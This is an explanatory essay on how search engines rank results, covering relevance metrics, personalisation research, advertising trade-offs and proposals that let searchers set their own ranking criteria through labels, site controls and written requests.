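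By weighing revenue against sessions per user, Bing also guarded against the most obvious abuse, filling pages with adverts. In another experiment, Bing added extra links to its adverts. Revenue rose, but the user measures got worse, probably because the adverts took up more of the page. Bing then showed fewer adverts per query, which made the overall effect on users neutral and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year.

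These experiments refute the claim that every dollar from adverts makes the searcher worse off, but they are weaker evidence that adverts do her no harm overall. Both changes were to adverts, not to the order of organic results, and the user measures can't show whether people who clicked on the longer titles found what they wanted or failed to scroll down to something better. "No significant harm" also means only that an experiment didn't detect any. Twenty changes that each reduced sessions by 0.1% would together reduce them by about 2%, even if each had passed its own test.

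## The case that relevance is too narrow a target

Some critics think a search engine would often fail the woman with the long-haired cat even if it had no adverts, and so nothing to gain from poor results, and had perfect click records showing how everyone had reacted to every page. It would still rank pages by relevance, and she cares about more than that. There are several arguments for this view, and they do not all support the same remedy.

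### One order for many people

Suppose two people type the same query, and the engine has two pages to show. One person wants only page A and the other wants only page B. If A comes first, the list's NDCG is 1 / log2(2) = 1.00 for the first person and 1 / log2(3) = 0.63 for the second. Putting B first swaps the scores, so the mean is 0.82 either way. No amount of data about the query can raise that mean, because the ranking would have to depend on which person was searching. If ten people each want a different page out of ten, the best possible mean is 0.45.

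A high average score can also hide people whom the ranking serves badly. If 90 of 100 people want page A and the other 10 want page B, putting A first gives a mean score of 0.96, but those 10 people get the wrong page at the top every time.

In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) measured how much real searchers differ. They asked 125 Microsoft employees to judge at least 40 results per query from Live Search, the company's engine at the time. Participants took queries from a diary of their own recent searches or from a list that included "cancer", "bread recipes" and "toilet train dog". They saw the results in random order and marked each one highly relevant, relevant or not relevant. Unlike Google's raters, they judged by what they themselves wanted. The researchers collected 699 sets of judgements on 119 queries.

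Participants often meant different things by the same words. For "cancer", one wanted information about treatments and another wanted the sign of the zodiac. A longer query could have solved that problem, but people also disagreed when their goals sounded the same. Three of them wrote, in almost identical words, that they wanted information about the company Microsoft. Of the 40 results, 26 seemed relevant to at least one of the three, but only six seemed relevant to more than one. The company's home page was the only result that all three found relevant to the same degree.

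*Characterizing the Value of Personalizing Search* (2007), an earlier paper by the same researchers on the first 15 participants, reports that these three people gave matching grades 62% of the time, compared with 56% for all queries with more than one judge. Having nearly identical stated goals therefore seems to have increased agreement only a little, at least for this query. Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz's *Beyond the Commons* reports agreement of at least 85% in older studies where judges rated how well pages fitted a topic rather than their own wishes, though the methods differ too much for an exact comparison.

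Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since few people would grade 40 results the same way twice. Participants who picked a query from the list also had to invent a goal for it. But all the participants worked for one company in one area, so the public may well disagree more.

The study also contains evidence that poor ordering can be a bigger problem than giving everyone the same list. For "slr digital camera", Live Search's order scored 0.52 for one participant and 0.23 for another. (This version of NDCG runs from 0 for the worst possible order to 1 for the best, so the scores aren't comparable with the 0.82 above.) The best single order for both would have scored 0.97 and 0.96. They wanted overlapping sets of pages, so one list could have satisfied them both almost perfectly.

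The 2007 paper supports the same conclusion. The best shared order improved DCG by 23% over the search engine's order, and the best individual orders improved it by 38%. About three-fifths of the possible gain therefore required no knowledge of who was searching. But the groups were small, and the shared order did worse as they grew, so the fraction would probably be lower for the millions of people a real engine serves.

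### Guessing who is searching

An engine can respond to these differences with personalisation, which means changing a user's results based on what it infers about her. Teevan and colleagues built a program that personalised results by re-ranking them. It indexed what a person had read or written on her computer, including web pages, emails, calendar entries and documents. When she searched, it looked for words that were more common in her files than in the results as a whole, and raised the results that contained them. It also raised pages she had visited before and, to a lesser extent, other pages from the same sites. When one of the researchers searched for "SIGIR", the program brought up a conference on information retrieval instead of the American inspector for the reconstruction of Iraq, whose office has the same abbreviation.

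Personalisation gave a small gain. The ordinary web ranking scored 0.57 on average, better than ranking by a person's files (0.47) or by their past visits (0.53). Combining all three raised the score to 0.59. In a five-week trial with 170 employees, the program showed three personalised results above the main list. People clicked there on 5.5% of queries, compared with 4.3% when the same space held ordinary results.

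Personalisation is hard partly because guessing what each searcher wants has to work better than always putting the more popular page first. In the two-page case, a correct guess scores 1.00 and a wrong one scores 0.63, so an engine that guesses correctly with probability g averages 0.63 + 0.37g. If it always puts the more popular page first, and a share m of searchers want that page, it averages 0.63 + 0.37m. Guessing is therefore worthwhile only when g is greater than m. If searchers are evenly split, the engine has to guess correctly more than half the time, but if 90% of them want the same page, it has to guess correctly more than 90% of the time.

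It therefore matters which queries an engine personalises. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, built models to predict which queries would benefit. One input was click entropy, which measures how widely people's clicks spread over the results. It equals −Σ p log2 p, where p is each result's share of the clicks. An even split between two pages gives 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and everyone clicking on the same page gives 0. Clicks probably understate how much people differ, because they cluster on results near the top.

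Even a search engine that infers goals well from a user's past behaviour can get one wrong, because her goal can change from one search to the next. If a cat owner is looking for a vacuum cleaner for her father, who has no pets and is slightly deaf, results based on her history will suit her rather than him, and she may not realise why. If she could tell the engine about her father, it might still give her poor results, but she would know that it hadn't used what she told it and could try again.

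Teevan and her colleagues preferred to guess people's goals because people describe them poorly. One participant explained the query "UW" as "information about UW", which could mean the University of Washington or the University of Wisconsin. Another said that "trailblazer" meant the Chevrolet car, not the basketball team, but didn't say whether they wanted prices or safety ratings. *Personalizing Search via Automated Analysis*, from the same line of research, reports that an inferred profile worked better than explicit relevance feedback, in which people mark the results they find relevant.

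People have also struggled to correct a program's guesses. Hearst (2009), in *Personalization in Search*, describes an experiment in which Ahn and colleagues let ten graduate students edit the weighted words that a program had inferred from their interest in news. Their edits made the recommendations significantly worse, and removing a word did about four times as much harm as adding one. Hearst suspects that a more transparent profile would have been easier to adjust. People who are bad at tuning weighted words may still be able to explain that they want a quiet machine for under $150.

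### What a topic match leaves out

Personalisation of this kind still mostly concerns subject matter. Researchers have argued for decades about what relevance means, but in practice they usually reduce it to whether a page is about the same topic as the query, which *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) calls "aboutness". Judges for TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems, receive a paragraph that defines which pages count as relevant. For a topic on diet and bone loss in elderly people, a page may count if it discusses just one of the listed nutrients, and the judges do not grade how good it is.

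Searchers also care about features of a page besides its topic, such as its date, depth or source. Fidel and Crandall, in a 1997 study that Teevan and colleagues cite, found that recency, genre, level of detail and usefulness for a current project affected whether a person considered a document relevant. Yang and Jeh, whose work Hearst describes, drew up criteria for alerts that notify people of new pages on a subject. They wanted pages that were new to the reader, not too similar to what she had already seen, and of high quality.

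The cat owner might get three reviews of quiet vacuum cleaners for flats with pets. One dates from 2014 and covers machines no longer sold, one comes from a shop, and one is the recent independent test she needs. A rater who considers only the topic would give each a 3, so any order scores a perfect 1.00. By her standards only the independent test is useful, and a list that ranks it third scores 0.50.

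This criticism applies more to academic tests than to Google, whose raters also grade the quality of each page. But each page gets one quality grade for everybody. A single grade works for honesty, since hardly anyone wants a fraudulent shop, but not for level of detail. A repairer may want the motor's exact specifications, while the cat owner would find them a distraction. Novelty depends on what she has already read, so a second review that repeats the first can be on topic, trustworthy and useless to her. The discount in NDCG accounts for the effort of reaching a result, but not the effort of using the page once it is open, and a 40-minute video can get the same grade as a short table of noise levels.

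An engine could in principle learn these preferences from enough records of each person's choices, but only if those choices reflect what the person wants.

### What people choose and what they endorse

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The platform in their model is designed only to make people happy, with no commercial motive, but it judges their happiness by how much they consume.

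Each user in the model has an impulsive side and a side that thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of the second side as her real ones. She looks at a series of items, such as videos. Four numbers determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested;
- W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere;
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested in more;
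- p is the chance that an item hooks her impulsive side, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to.

While she is interested, she views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the items are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Altogether:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

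net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she foresees this and stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, making the items harder to resist has these effects:

| Chance of being hooked (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can observe only how many items the user views. As p rises, that number climbs steadily until she suddenly quits, and the setting that looks best to the platform, p = 0.80, gives her no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens in their model when only p changes. If she views more because the items hold her interest for longer, with their value unchanged, she benefits too, as with the salad.

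She can also watch more and benefit less when impulse plays no part (p = 0). A single video that is worth 5 to her and answers her question completely (q = 0) gives a net benefit of 4. A series that is worth 1.5 per part and holds her interest for five parts on average (q = 0.8) gives a net benefit of only 2.5, although she watches five times as much.

The overlong series fits search better than the crisps do. If the cat owner needs one table of noise levels, she may spend 15 minutes on a padded review before she finds it, and an engine that counts long visits in a page's favour could rank that review higher. The rest of the model fits search less well, because Kleinberg and colleagues designed it for feeds, in which the platform chooses the next item and the user only has to keep scrolling. A searcher states part of her goal before she sees any results, and usually stops when she has finished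 her task. Bing's criterion for judging experiments also favours frequent returns rather than long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a similar check, because long sessions combined with a falling number of users suggest that people are consuming more than they want.

They also extend the model to people who choose from several options, which is closer to a results page. Here a title or picture can trigger the impulse before the user has weighed the alternatives. If each of ten links independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The danger is probably greater in searches about celebrities, bargains or alarming symptoms than in searches for vacuum cleaner reviews. Some people also type the query on impulse.

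The model is theoretical, but experiments on search provide evidence of a different gap between what people do and what they say they want. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about subjects such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a query to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the queries leaned in one direction, as "caffeine health risks" does. The queries tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

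The wording of a query can affect decisions. Leung and Urminsky told 346 students in the Netherlands to search for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine, and then offered them an energy drink to take home. Among those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

In the studies that asked about motives, only 5% to 11% of people said they had written their query to support a belief. But the most relevant result for a one-sided query is often a one-sided page. In several studies, Leung and Urminsky secretly gave some people a broader set of results than they had asked for. Those people came away with different beliefs from people who saw results for their own query, yet they rated the results about as useful and relevant. The ratings might have differed by too little to detect, and most of these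 experiments used a subject chosen because opinions on it are easy to change. Still, if users find two lists equally relevant but come away from them with different beliefs, a search engine can't use relevance to decide which list to show.

### Who decides what is good for the searcher

An engine that broadens the results for "caffeine health risks" gives the searcher something she didn't ask for. Coghlan and colleagues examine when that is justified, using an approach from medical ethics. Emanuel and Emanuel had described several ways a doctor can treat a patient's wishes, and Coghlan and colleagues propose four roles for a search engine, each named after a human occupation. The table applies these roles to one of their example queries, the false claim "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans".

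| Role | Response to the query |
|---|---|
| Customer Servant | Returns pages that match the words |
| Librarian | Uses other clues, such as earlier searches, to work out what the person is looking for |
| Journalist | Moves accurate pages up and misleading ones down, but still provides some of what the person wanted |
| Teacher | Fills the first pages with expert material, including on how conspiracy theories start, and may remove misleading pages |

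Coghlan and colleagues think that today's engines act as Librarians for most queries, but they do not argue that one role is always best. A Librarian usually respects people's wishes better than a Customer Servant, because people express the same need in different words, such as "closest vaccine centre" and "open covid clinic". They defend the Journalist with John Stuart Mill's principle that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. False claims about a contagious disease might meet that condition, although some people read such claims out of curiosity or to refute them. The Teacher seems to them out of proportion to the danger, since people could protect themselves and their families without understanding the pandemic deeply.

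These roles separate two complaints about relevance. The cat owner's complaint is that the engine doesn't know about her budget or her thin walls. A better Librarian could fix that without anyone else deciding what was good for her. A Journalist or a Teacher pursues aims that she may not share, so someone has to choose those aims for her. To demote harmful pages automatically, an engine would need examples that people had graded for harmfulness, and Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear who should decide what counts as harmful. Profit might influence a company's decision, and politics a government's.

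Defenders of relevance can reply that it avoids most of these disputes because raters can grade it and researchers can repeat the test. They can also cite *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, in which Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues compared relevance scores with people's preferences between search engine rankings and found that people preferred the systems that scored higher. This is good evidence that relevance is a useful proxy, but someone can prefer one list to another without finding what she needed in either.

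What people endorse on reflection is harder to measure. An engine could ask users afterwards whether they were glad of the time they spent, but Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce far less data than behaviour does. They suggest using surveys to check whether heavier use correlates with greater satisfaction, and relying on behavioural data only where it does.

An engine that ranks by relevance still makes value judgements. In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines systematically give prominence to some sites and kinds of site and exclude others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They considered this a political matter as well as a technical one. PageRank, for example, is based on links, so it favours pages that are already well known. A book chapter, *Does Google shape what we know?*, takes a milder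 view, in which an algorithm rules but users determine the outcome. Users' clicks do influence the order, but Google's engineers decided how much clicks, links and raters' grades should count.

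## The case for letting users see and set the ranking criteria

Some critics of relevance would let searchers make part of that decision themselves through ranking controls, which are settings that change the order of results. They propose that a search engine show properties of each page, such as its date, depth or number of adverts, and reorder the results by the properties the searcher picks. The woman with the long-haired cat could ask for recent independent tests that measure noise, on pages without too many adverts. When she shops for her father, she could drop the criteria for noise and pet hair.

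In *Search Engines That Give Users Control Over Their Results*, the information scientist Lewandowski concedes that personalisation makes sense, because a few keywords carry little information. But searchers can't see whether or how Google has personalised their results. Most people have seen only one standard order for years, and Lewandowski thinks they would learn something just from finding out that other orders are possible. Complex queries and advanced search forms let expert searchers control which pages appear, but not how the engine ranks them, and ordinary users rarely use these tools. He suspects that control over the ranking would benefit people more than another slight improvement in relevance.

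Other advocates argue that behavioural signals miss some of what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, give the example of someone who wants to watch long, thoughtful history videos but has never done so. Her past choices don't show that wish, but she could state it in a sentence. They would still use behavioural data for what people never put into words.

A third argument is that adjustable ranking would give users bargaining power. *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (Malchik and Feigenbaum, 2022) describes an unspoken negotiation between users and ad-funded services. The services want as much data and attention as they can get, while users want to give only what keeps the services running. One user who objects changes nothing, but if thousands moved pages with cookie banners down their results, publishers would lose visitors and have a reason to remove the banners.

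Any such system needs information about each page, a way for people to state preferences, and a rule for combining those preferences with relevance.

### Where information about pages comes from

The search engine is the obvious source of data for these criteria, because it already has a copy of every page in its index and can look up dates, measure length and count adverts. But an engine that makes its money from advertising has little reason to help people avoid pages full of adverts, especially if it sold some of those adverts. Site owners know even more about their pages, including whether a manufacturer paid for a review, but they also have the strongest motive to lie about it.

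Malchik and Feigenbaum, computer scientists at Yale, wanted labels that anyone could supply. Older labelling systems, used mostly for parental controls, worked only if people trusted whoever wrote the labels. In their system, PURE, a label is a short piece of text such as "haspopup", attached to a page's address with the value 1 if it applies and −1 if it does not. Their search program, PURESearch, decides which sources to believe by comparing their labels with the user's own:

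reputation = 1 − 2 × (share of a source's labels that conflict with the user's)

A source that conflicts with her in one case out of ten has a reputation of 0.8. If it conflicts with her in half or more of the cases, its reputation is zero and the program ignores it. For each page, PURESearch averages the labels it has found, weighted by reputation. If a source with a reputation of 0.8 reports a pop-up and one with a reputation of 0.2 reports none, the result is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6, where 1 means the page certainly has a pop-up and −1 means it certainly does not.

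Few people want to label web pages. Malchik and Feigenbaum expect most users to join a "data co-op", a membership organisation like a trade union, whose staff would maintain labels and default settings in return for dues. Members could then use PURESearch without labelling anything. But the published formula gives a source no reputation until it has labelled something that the user, or a source she ranks as her equal, has also labelled. Members who label nothing would therefore have to rank the co-op as their equal, and would be back to trusting whoever wrote the labels, although they could stop paying dues if they were dissatisfied.

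Friends and colleagues can also supply labels. Hearst describes MyWeb, a Yahoo service from the 2000s that let people mark pages they found useful. A researcher who searched for "visualization" could choose to see the pages that others in her field had marked. She knew whose judgement she was relying on, but only a few pages would have had any marks.

Language models could fill in the gaps, because they can read far more pages than volunteers can. Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, had models grade short passages from 0 to 3 on four criteria:

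- exactness, or how precisely the passage answers the query;
- topicality, whether it is about the whole query and not just one word of it;
- coverage, how much of the passage deals with the query;
- contextual fit, whether it gives useful background.

The model grades each of the four criteria in a separate request, and one of two methods then combines the grades into a single relevance grade. The first method adds them up. A total of 10 to 12 gives a 3, 7 to 9 gives a 2, 5 or 6 gives a 1, and anything lower gives a 0, so a passage with grades of 3, 3, 2 and 1 gets a 2. The second method shows the model the four grades, the query and the passage, and asks it for an overall grade. Anyone can check the sum, but the second method doesn't fix how the model weighs the grades.

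Farzi designed this method to replace human graders in tests of search systems, where the aim is to rank competing systems in the same order as human grades would. Grading on separate criteria worked better than asking for a single grade, even with a small model. That is encouraging for automatic page labelling, but a method can rank systems correctly and still misjudge many individual pages. All four criteria also concern how a passage fits a query. Telling an independent vacuum cleaner test from a disguised advert is probably harder for a model, because the advert's writer is trying to prevent it.

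### How searchers state their preferences

The simplest control is a menu. Glover, Lawrence and colleagues (1999), at the research institute of the electronics company NEC, designed a metasearch engine, which passes a query on to other search engines and merges their results. Ordinary metasearch engines didn't let users specify that they wanted, for instance, research papers or personal homepages. In the NEC design, that choice could affect which engines received the query, how the query was reworded, and how the results were ordered. A later paper by Freyne and colleagues cites NEC's next version, Inquirus 2, as an example of asking people for the context that their queries lack. A menu takes one click, but it covers only the needs its designers thought of.

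Google patented a slider that lets users set how much their interests affect the ranking. *Variable personalization of search results in a search engine* (Haveliwala, Jeh and Kamvar, 2010) describes a system that starts from a list of topics the user has chosen. In the patent's example, a sports fan who searches for "drug testing in baseball" may want to know which teams test their players, while someone interested in politics wants to read about legislation. Each topic has a set of websites, and each site has a boost value that reflects its relevance to the topic. The engine can multiply a page's relevance score by this boost. The slider, which appears on the results page, determines how much of the boost applies. It would normally start at zero, so that users first see the results ranked without regard to their interests.

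Suppose a general news report scores 0.8 and has no boost, while a page from a politics site scores 0.6 and has a boost of 1.5. With the slider at zero, the news report comes first. At full strength, the politics page scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 and overtakes it. At half strength, if the engine applies half of the increase, the politics page scores 0.75 and stays second. The engine works out the rankings for several slider positions in advance and sends them to the browser, so the list changes as soon as the user moves the slider, without another request to Google.

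Google applied for the patent in December 2004. American patents normally last 20 years from the application, plus any extension for delays at the patent office, so this one has expired or soon will. According to Hearst, an early version of Google's personalised search asked people to specify their interests. The controls Google has introduced more recently let users choose sites.

Users can also rearrange the results by hand, as Google's SearchWiki once allowed. *Rants* (Gao and Jan, 2010) describes a system of this kind. When a user moved a result up one place, Rants recorded only that she wanted it above the page it had passed for that query, because people may mean different things by the same move. She could also require a page to stay in the top three, so that new pages she had never compared it with could not push it out. Rants could apply an edit for everyone in a chosen group if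 enough members had made it, and could carry edits over from the query "David DeWitt" to "David J. DeWitt".

Editing results by hand suits queries that people repeat. The cat owner will probably not buy another vacuum cleaner for years, and her edit records which page she preferred but not why. If she moved a review up because it had noise measurements, that would not help her when she looked for a quiet dishwasher.

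Most controls available to the public work on whole sites. Lewandowski describes two engines of the early 2020s, You.com and Neeva, that let people give a source a thumbs up or down to see it more or less often. Neeva closed its search engine in 2023, and You.com turned to AI assistants. Kagi lets users block a site, lower it, raise it or pin it to the top, and applies the choice to all their later searches. It charges a subscription and shows no adverts, so it has no advertising income to lose if users block the sites that advertise most. If the cat owner knows two or three good testers of household appliances, she can raise them and block the shops that keep getting in the way. But raising good sites requires her to know which ones they are, and she often uses a search engine because she doesn't.

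Brave, which runs a search engine with its own index, introduced Goggles in 2022 and still offered them in 2025. A Goggle is a file of rules for raising, lowering or discarding pages whose addresses match a pattern. Anyone can write one and publish it for others to apply to their searches. Someone who follows the appliance trade could maintain a Goggle for independent tests, and the cat owner could use it without knowing any of the sites on the list. She would have to trust its author, though she or someone else could read the rules. Because the rules match addresses, they can't distinguish a careful test from a padded one on the same site unless somebody lists the pages individually.

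Google lets users favor particular sites through Preferred Sources, which it launched in the United States and India in mid-August 2025, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Google launches new 'preferred sources' feature* (2025). Users tap a star beside Top Stories, the news box on the results page, and pick outlets they want to see there more often. Google announced the worldwide version in April 2026 in *Preferred Sources is now available in all languages*. Its AI answers can also mark a chosen site with a "preferred" badge. Only whole domains and subdomains qualify, according to a Google guide for site owners, so a reader can't pick only a newspaper's appliance reviews unless those have their own subdomain.

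In early December 2026, Google merged this feature with the button for following publishers in Discover, the feed of suggested articles in its app. *Google Favorites Combines Preferred Sources & Follow* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the merged feature, Favorites, applies to Top Stories, Discover and the AI features in search. Google carries over people's earlier choices, so they do not have to choose again (Keverenge, 2026, *Google's new Favorites feature unifies your preferred sources across Search and Discover*). Google does not list the ordinary search results among the places where favourites apply. The cat owner can therefore influence which newspapers tell her about a vacuum cleaner recall, but not which reviews come first when she wants to buy one.

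In August 2026, Loew (2026) announced a set of new personalisation features for Google in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*. That month, people also became able to tune Google's Discover feed by typing requests in their own words, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Preferred Sources gains 255,000 selections since late May*. This is closer to what the advocates have in mind than a list of favourite publishers, since a sentence can also describe a kind of page.

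### Combining preferences with relevance

Once an engine has a score for each property and knows how much the searcher cares about each one, it can weight the scores and add them up. Suppose it has scored three vacuum cleaner reviews from 0 to 1 on relevance, freedom from adverts, and depth. The cat owner gives relevance a weight of 0.4 and the other two properties 0.3 each.

| Page | Relevance | Freedom from adverts | Depth | Weighted score |
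|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.59 |

Relevance alone would give the order A, C, B. With her weights, B scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.79 and the order becomes B, C, A. Page A matches her query slightly better than the others, but it is short and full of adverts, so it falls from first place to last.

She doesn't need to choose the weights precisely. If adverts and depth split the remaining weight equally, B stays first until relevance has about 78% of the total, and the original order returns only above 80%. People who can't say whether depth deserves 0.3 or 0.25 could still use such a control, at least when the pages differ as much as these do.

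A weighted sum can also rank a barely relevant page too high. A long article about carpets, with no adverts, might score 0.1 for relevance and 1.0 for each of the other properties. Its total would be 0.64, higher than C's, although it has almost nothing to do with vacuum cleaners. An engine can prevent this by requiring a minimum relevance before it considers anything else, or by multiplying the scores instead of adding them.

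PURESearch multiplies. It takes the relevance score from another search engine and adjusts it once for each label that the user cares about. With q as the size of the averaged label, from 0 to 1, the adjustment is

× (1 + q) if the label counts in the page's favour

÷ (1 + q) if it counts against the page

A label that certainly applies therefore doubles the score if she likes it and halves the score if she dislikes it. In the disputed pop-up example, the averaged label was 0.6, so if she dislikes pop-ups, a page with a relevance of 0.8 drops to 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.50. A liked label and a disliked label of equal strength cancel out. The carpet article would need more than two liked labels that certainly apply to score above 0.4.

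Scores from different sources may also not be comparable. Among the top results for a query, relevance might vary only between 0.90 and 0.92, while freedom from adverts runs from 0 to 1. With the cat owner's weights, relevance could change a page's total by at most 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, and adverts by up to 0.3. Relevance would hardly affect the order, even though she meant it to be the most important criterion. Carroll and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined two scores for films, and got better results by ranking the films on each score separately and then combining the ranks.

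Some preferences should be filters rather than weights. If the cat owner can't spend more than $150, a page's depth can't make up for a $400 price, and it's better to filter the page out. But a filter would also remove an ideal machine at $151, so an engine should probably prompt her to mark which preferences are firm.

### Adding a written request to the score

CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll and colleagues built, lets people state their preferences in ordinary sentences. They designed it for recommender systems, which choose films, videos or posts for people who have not typed a query. These systems usually predict several reactions, such as whether a person will like or comment on an item, multiply each prediction by a weight, and add the results. CTRL-Rec adds one more term:

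score(u, i, r) = base score(u, i) + w × v(u, i, r)

Here u is the user, i is the item, r is her written request, and v is an estimate of how satisfied she would be with the item given that request. The weight w is how much her request counts relative to her past behaviour. The request can be about the moment, such as "Movies with a green ogre", or a standing rule, such as never to recommend war films. The company would normally set w, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that it could let users set it.

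A language model can estimate v by reading the request and a description of the item. A service with a billion items would then need a billion such readings for every new request, which is far too slow and expensive. CTRL-Rec instead trains a smaller pair of models to imitate the judgements of a large one. One model turns the request into a list of numbers and the other does the same for each item:

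v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The dot means the system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the request's list were (0.8, 0.6), a film with the list (0.9, 0.2) would score 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84, and a film with the list (0.1, 0.7) would score 0.08 + 0.42 = 0.50. Real lists are much longer. The system can calculate the items' lists in advance, so a new request needs only one pass through a language model and some quick arithmetic.

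To train the models, Carroll and colleagues had one language model generate requests of ten kinds for people in MovieLens, a large public collection of film ratings. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored how well randomly chosen films fitted each request, which produced 220,000 examples. No human wrote the requests or checked the scores one by one, so CTRL-Rec learned from a language model's estimates of what would satisfy a person.

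The first test measured how far a request could move someone's recommendations. It took two random MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's top ten films resemble the second's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. A language model, playing a user who could see the target list, then wrote requests and revised them up to three times, which closed about 30% to 45% of the remaining gap. Few real users know their ideal list in advance, so the test measures what such requests can do when written skillfully.

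Carroll and colleagues also recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a website where people rate films. Each had eight minutes to look for ideal recommendations using only filters and eight minutes using both filters and CTRL-Rec, in varying order. The first three rows are average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
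| Control over the recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with the recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Films they had already seen | 15% | 5% |
| Films they marked as interesting | 14% | 16% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last. People did not find writing requests much more tiring than using filters. One participant began with a detailed request and then made it vaguer because she did not want to get exactly what she had asked for. But the participants were film enthusiasts, some of them contacts of the researchers, and they knew which version had the new feature. The study shows that such people like the control, but it provides much less evidence about whether they enjoyed the films afterwards.

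Web search could use many of the same techniques. Google's RankEmbed already compares queries and pages in much the same way, so an engine could treat a request such as "independent tests only, nothing from shops" as a second list. Keeping the lists up to date for a whole web index would be expensive, but engines already spend a similar amount on ordinary retrieval.

The balance between the two scores would have to change more. In the Letterboxd study, Carroll and colleagues set w to 0.995. If the two weights add up to 1, one place in the ranking by request counted as much as 199 places in the ranking by past behaviour. MovieLens has about 87,000 films, so past behaviour mostly affected the order of films that fitted the request about equally well. That works for films, where someone who asks for a green ogre may be happy with any film that has one. But a searcher has also typed a query,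 and if relevance to it counted for as little as past behaviour did here, a request for independent tests would bring up tests of products the searcher hadn't asked about.

The descriptions would have to change too. CTRL-Rec represents each film with a summary that a language model generated from its existing knowledge. A summary of a web page would leave out much of what the cat owner cares about, such as whether a pop-up covers the text or who paid the reviewer. An engine would need to add labels of the kind PURESearch uses to the description. Written requests are therefore a better way to state preferences, but the engine would still have to gather information about pages.

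CTRL-Rec also scores each item on its own, so it can't handle a request about the list as a whole, such as half comedies and half thrillers. Searchers often have wishes like this. If the cat owner doesn't want a second review that repeats the first, the engine has to compare each result with the ones above it.

### Gaming, missing pages and the choice of properties

Site owners will want any label that moves their pages up the results. A shop could build a good reputation in PURESearch by labelling other people's pages honestly, then lie about its own. If five of its 100 labels are lies and the rest are correct, a user who checks all 100 still gives it a reputation of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90. Malchik and Feigenbaum suggest borrowing a method that limits how much influence a dishonest rater can gain by creating fake accounts. They also point out that a web server can send different content to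 each visitor, so a labeller may see a clean page while a user sees a pop-up.

She can at least correct that label herself. Malchik and Feigenbaum prefer labels like this one, which a user can check at a glance, but such labels tend to concern nuisances. She most wants a label saying that the reviewer is independent, which she can't verify by looking. For labels like that, Malchik and Feigenbaum would rely on trusted organisations or on legal liability for false statements. Labels from language models have other weaknesses. Farzi notes that a slight change in the wording of an instruction can drastically change a model's grade, and cites research by Alaofi and colleagues in which models judged irrelevant passages to be relevant because they shared words with the query. Site owners could exploit this error by stuffing pages with the words of likely queries, as they have done since the 1990s.

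User control might make gaming search rankings less profitable, because a site owner can't optimise a page for a single ranking if everyone has a different one. But if most people keep the defaults or use the same popular Goggle, site owners can still optimise for the ranking those people share.

Re-ranking can also reorder only the pages that the engine has already retrieved, a limit that honest labels can't remove. Rants fetched 40 pages from Google for each query. Suppose 2% of the pages that match the cat owner's query are independent tests, and that they are no more likely than others to rank highly. The chance that none of them is among the first 40 is 0.98^40, or about 45%, and in that case no slider setting will help her. With the first 400 pages, that chance falls to about one in 3,000.

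An engine can avoid the problem by retrieving more pages, by changing the query, as NEC's design did, or by using the searcher's preferences during retrieval. CTRL-Rec uses preferences this way, which Carroll and colleagues consider its main advantage over systems that have a language model reorder a short list. But only the company that runs the index can change retrieval. PURESearch runs on the user's own computer, which keeps the user's settings from the engine but also limits it to the results the engine sends.

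Somebody also has to decide which properties people can choose from. If an engine offers sliders for date and depth but not for adverts, users may feel in control without being able to change what bothers them most. Google's Favorites offers only one property, the publisher. PURE allows any label, but someone has to apply it to enough pages before it affects results, so it would serve common complaints better than rare needs. In a data co-op, the staff who write the default settings would have much of the power that Google's engineers have now, though members could leave or write their own settings.

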